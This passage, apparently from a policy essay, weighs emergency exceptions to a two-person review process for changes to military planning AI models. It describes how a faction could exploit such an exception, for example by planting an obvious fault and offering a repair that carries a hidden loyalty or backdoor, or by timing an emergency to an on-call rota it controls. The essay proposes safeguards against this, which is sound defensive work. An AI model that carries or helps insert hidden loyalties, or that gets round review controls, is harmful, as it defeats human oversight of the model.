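Some changes can't wait 5.5 days. If an enemy has found a phrase that makes a planning model reveal secret information, each day of review gives them another day to use it. An office could let one person approve an urgent change and have others review it later. Nobody appears to have tested such an exception in a training pipeline, so the arguments for and against it rest on reasoning and experience with other safeguards.

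An emergency exception may be the easiest way for a faction to get a change approved. If one of its members can declare an emergency and approve the change alone, the faction can avoid the random draw, as the customs ring in Madagascar did. Even if the office uses the exception for only 2% of its changes, or 48 a year, the faction needs to control only one of them.

A faction could also create the emergency, or wait for a real one, when people would be frightened and in a hurry. To create one, it could plant an obvious fault in a model, wait for someone to find it, and offer a repair that contains a hidden loyalty. It could also send reviewers away until no valid pair was left, then complain that the rules had stopped the office from working. The Air Force's rule that war plan exercises are not emergencies would be hard to apply here, because Hegseth tells officials in his memo to approach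 subjective questions about risk "as if we were at war".

Later review would probably expose many of these tricks. If the office drew two new reviewers from the 40, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was honest. But by then the altered model would already be in use. Reviewers could restore the earlier version within hours, but they couldn't undo the advice the altered model had given or any loyalties it might have passed to models it helped train. Most of the fighting in the Turkish coup attempt took place in a single night, so a review three days later would have come too late to offer any protection.

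The safest exception would let one person switch a model off or return to an earlier approved version, but not train anything new. This would be enough for many emergencies, though soldiers might lose a useful tool for a few days. A faction could also try to disable a model that hindered its plans, so the office would still need to review every shutdown. The exception would also have to exclude versions that reviewers had withdrawn, or the faction could use it to restore a backdoor that somebody had already removed.

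For urgent changes that do need new training, the office could keep reviewers on call. If each reviewer took two hours on average, both would finish in three hours on average, much less time than most training runs take. With two people on call each week, each of the 40 would serve two or three weeks a year. But the faction could also read the rota. If the pairs were random, there would be a 64% chance that its members held both places in at least one week of the year, and it could time its emergency for that week. The office should therefore keep a larger group on call, perhaps six people, and draw the two reviewers only after someone has submitted the change. Each person would then be on call for about eight weeks a year.
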